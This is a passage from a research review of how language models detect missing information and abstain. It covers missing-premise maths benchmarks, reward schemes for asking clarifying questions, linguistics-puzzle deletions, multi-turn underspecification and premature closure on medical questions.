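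Deciding when to answer proved hard. A buzzer that answered as soon as the guesser's confidence passed a fixed threshold scored only 0.013 on this measure. It interrupted far too early, which fits the overconfidence that Feng and colleagues found on reduced questions. A neural buzzer that used the scores of the guesser's top ten answers and tracked how the guesses changed from word to word scored 0.302. A buzzer that always answered at the best moment would have scored 0.502.

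Guessers trained on complete questions learned to rely on the easy clues at the end and made too little use of the hard ones at the start, which is the opposite of settling on an answer too early. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore trained the guessers on single sentences.

In quizbowl, the later words of a question make the answer easier to find but do not change it. Other tests remove information that the answer depends on, so a model that still gives a definite answer has made a mistake, even if that answer matches the original one.

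### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such questions formally. Let P be the premises of a problem, Q its question and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow logically from the premises. Removing a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without Pᵢ, Q)| ≠ 1

so that the full problem has exactly one answer and the shortened one does not. In one of their source problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in a week. The answer is 540. Without the length of a sprint, no answer follows.

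Fan and colleagues built four sets of questions:

| Source | Questions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 50 | A program combined undefined variables, as in "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" |
| SVAMP (elementary arithmetic) | 300 | They joined each story to the question from another story |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 582 | They removed one numerical condition at random |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 58 | They removed one necessary premise by hand |

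They checked the SVAMP and GSM8K questions by hand, to discard any that still had an answer. A response counted as an abstention if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the results for five of the models on GSM8K, where the last three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering:

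| Model | Abstained, premise missing | Tokens, premise missing | Tokens, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 103 | 156 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The reasoning models generally wrote two to four times as much when a question was missing a premise, while the other models wrote about the same amount or less. Fan and colleagues conclude that models not trained for reasoning handle these questions better. That is true of most of the models they tested, but o1 abstained more often than any other model in the table, so a model that reasons at length can still abstain.

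Models also abstained more often when the gap was easier to see. When the story was about cookies and the question about pencils, GPT-4o abstained in 96.3% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 84.3%. On the competition problems, the figures were 15.4% and 3.8%. A model may have to work out most of the solution to a hard problem before it can tell that a premise is missing.

The longer responses show that the deletion affected the models even when they went on to answer. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem had a solution in 95.5% of its responses to the GSM8K questions, on average by the second step of its reasoning, but it abstained in only 16.5% of them. A test that recorded only the final answers would have missed this doubt. The 95.5% figure includes passing doubts, and it would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for complete problems.

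*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often models detect that information is missing and how often they abstain. The models tested, both commercial and open, abstained on between 18.6% and 41.4% of questions with missing information. After reinforcement learning on such questions, the abstention rate of one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, rose from 21.1% to 63.6%, but it detected the gap in 77.8% of cases. If every abstention followed a detection, the model abstained in about 82% of the cases where it detected the gap. For a second model, the share was 81%.

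To close this gap, Gu and colleagues trained models to first judge whether the question has an answer, and to stop if it does not. The models then abstained in nearly every case where they had detected the problem. This is unsurprising because the training rewarded that consistency, but it shows that models can learn the habit. The remaining failures are questions where the model does not detect the missing information.

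### Alternatives to a bare refusal

A refusal is safe but not very helpful. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, rank five kinds of response and use the ranking as a reward in reinforcement learning. Applied to the problem about James, it looks like this:

| Response | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | 1.0 | How long is each sprint? |
| Answer conditionally | 0.6 | Nine times the length of a sprint |
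| Abstain | 0.3 | The problem does not give enough information |
| State an assumption | −0.3 | 540 metres, if each sprint is 60 metres |
| Invent a value silently | −1.0 | 540 metres |

The numbers reflect a preference, and other rankings are defensible. Someone who wants a rough figure might prefer an answer based on a stated assumption to a refusal, and a clarifying question is of little use in an automated system where nobody will reply.

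Tong and colleagues scored models by these categories on 274 human-checked problems. Qwen3-8B initially scored 22.8. After reinforcement learning on answerable problems only, its score fell to 8.7, while its accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems rose from 83.7% to 93.9%. When about 30% of the training problems had a missing premise, its score was 51.7 and its GSM8K accuracy was 91.5%.

All three versions come from the same model, so this comparison is good evidence that rewarding only correct final answers made the model more likely to supply an answer when none existed. A version trained only to refuse such problems scored 48.7, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning to ask or to answer conditionally. Feng and colleagues' entropy training on reduced questions had a similar aim, but it could only make a network less certain of its answer.

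### The Question Damage Score

Removing a premise by hand requires someone to judge whether it is necessary. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) propose a way to calculate this for puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. In each puzzle, the solver sees some sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The examples contain everything the solver needs.

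The Question Damage Score of an example is the number of questions that would lose a necessary word if that example were deleted:

D_Q(j) = the number of questions for which some word in the question or its correct answer occurs in example j and in no other example

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains the word *hoti* ("is"). Two questions need this word, and deleting the example leaves a solver no direct way to learn it. A puzzle is fragile if any of its examples scores above zero, and robust otherwise. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 were fragile.

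Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of every puzzle, one missing a randomly chosen example and the other missing the highest-scoring example. They told three models to rely only on the examples and to write "N/A" for any question the examples did not settle. Separately, they showed each model the original puzzle with its answers and asked whether the altered version still had a solution.

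| Model | Abstained on original (of 53 puzzles) | Abstained only after a deletion (of 106 versions) | Judged unsolvable (of 46 fragile puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 21 | 28 |

GPT-5.4 never abstained because of a deletion, although as a judge it rated half of the fragile puzzles unsolvable. Claude abstained more often, but almost equally often after random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so its abstentions did not closely match the damage. This comparison is imperfect because a random deletion can also remove a necessary word. The counts are per puzzle and include cases where a model produced no output. A deletion usually damages only some of a puzzle's questions, so a model should abstain on those and answer the rest. Counting abstentions per question would show whether it does.

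The score treats a word as any string of characters between spaces, so it is easy to compute for 52 languages but only approximate. If "cats" occurs only in the deleted example but "cat", "dog" and "dogs" occur elsewhere, a solver can still construct "cats". The models classified between 13 and 23 of the fragile puzzles as solvable after the deletion, and an answer may be justified in some of these. The score can also miss puzzles that the deletion makes unsolvable, because it ignores word order and grammar that only the deleted example may have illustrated.

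Gemini judged that something essential was missing from 21 puzzles on which it scored at least as well as it had before the deletion, and it scored better on seven of them. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. Majmudar and Filatova think reasoning from the remaining examples can't easily explain such results, and since the puzzles are public, the model may have answered from memory. But the scores average over all of a puzzle's questions, including those that the deletion left intact. Each model also attempted each version only once, so some of the improvements could be ordinary variation between runs. Contrary to the paper's assumption, equal scores do not necessarily mean that the model gave identical answers.

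### Questions given over several turns

In a conversation, the user may supply the missing part of a question later. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces give the rate, the target and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last piece might say three hours, but the correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

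A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The tested model could reply as it liked, and the conversation ended when it gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Fifteen models were each tested ten times on every instruction. On average, they performed 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording did not cause most of the drop.

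Laban and Hayashi then grouped the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. They could do this only for the maths and programming tasks, because in the other four tasks the models usually attempted one on the first turn.

| First attempt came in the | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
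| Last fifth | 64.4 |

Their explanation is that an early answer contains guesses about what the user has not yet said, and these guesses then conflict with the later pieces. Differences between models cannot account for the pattern, since all fifteen scored higher in the last fifth than in the first. However, three models scored lower in the last fifth than in the fourth, including DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 66.4 to 50.2.

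The grouping may produce part of the difference. An attempt on the first turn belongs to the first fifth only if the conversation has at least five turns, so that group contains only problems with many pieces, which may be harder. The rule for ending a conversation could matter even more. If the fifths refer to the turns that took place, a correct first attempt ends the conversation and so always falls in the last fifth. The other groups would then contain only conversations in which the first attempt was wrong. However, a model that starts early has more chances to find the right answer, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

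In a further experiment, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of each conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in this condition, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. The final message held all the information in both cases, so something earlier in the conversation lowered the score. A likely cause is the model's own premature answers. Correct programs that models reached over several turns were on average 27% longer than those written from the full instruction, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. Not all models are harmed in this way, since restating the question was enough for most of those that Teja and colleagues tested.

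Early answering therefore probably causes some of the loss, but probably less than the full gap between 30.9 and 64.4. The ten runs of each problem would allow a fairer comparison between early and late first attempts by the same model on the same problem. An even better test would be to tell the model, in a randomly chosen half of the runs, to wait until the user has finished before answering.

### Premature closure in medical questions

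Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, looked for the same error in five language models. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. The instructions allowed a model to abstain if no option was appropriate. A second version of the prompt added that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that an option was correct, and that withholding judgement is always safer than guessing. These are the shares of questions without a correct option on which the models chose an answer anyway:

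| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The safety prompt lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, but it also became less accurate on the questions that still had a correct option. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions, but with the prompt they still chose an answer on roughly half of the questions where none was correct.

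In this test the question is complete but an answer option is missing, so it is a milder version of the problem a classifier faces when the right answer is not on its list. Some of the remaining options may also be defensible. For example, if a question asks for the best next step in treatment and that step is missing, the second-best may still be reasonable.

Handler and colleagues also used questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, which are closer to questions with a part missing. For 181 of them, doctors had judged that more context was necessary but that nothing suggested an emergency. One patient, for example, described recurring hand tremors and little else. The models answered between 73% (GPT-5.4) and 96% (DeepSeek R1) of these questions without asking for clarification. On 180 questions that lacked context but might have been urgent, the error rate was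 only 5% to 36%.

Handler and colleagues infer that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing information as such. But the two rates measure different errors. On the urgent questions, a model failed only if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care, so it could pass without asking for any of the missing details. The difference between the rates may therefore come partly from the marking criteria. GPT-5.4, one of the five models, also marked the answers, although a second judge agreed with it fairly well (κ = 0.685).

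The safety prompt helped less here than on the exam questions, reducing premature closure by 4 to 8 percentage points across all 861 HealthBench questions in the study. On questions with enough context, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in 3.5% of cases with either prompt, so the safety prompt did not make them needlessly cautious.

### Settling before the reasoning is complete

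A model can also have the whole question and settle on an answer before it has finished its written reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In their main task, the model had to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even and write a five-line response with the verdict at the end. After each token, they computed

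δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

from the probabilities that the model assigned to continuing with either verdict. They considered the answer settled once δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, and never switched sides before the verdict appeared. This is a convergence point measured along the response instead of the question.

The verdict became visible after 43 tokens on average, and the preference had settled 17 tokens earlier. In a task that compared two sums, the preference settled 31 tokens before the verdict. The model got 16% of those comparisons wrong, but its preference just before the verdict always matched the answer it gave, so the measure tracks the model's answer rather than the correct one.

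An early preference does not mean the written reasoning is fake, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it does. The model may have settled because it had just written down the sum and only had to fill in the remaining lines of the required format. An early preference also does not indicate that the question is missing anything. A person who asks whether 3 + 5 + 2 + 4 is even has supplied everything the model needs, so asking for more information would be the wrong response.
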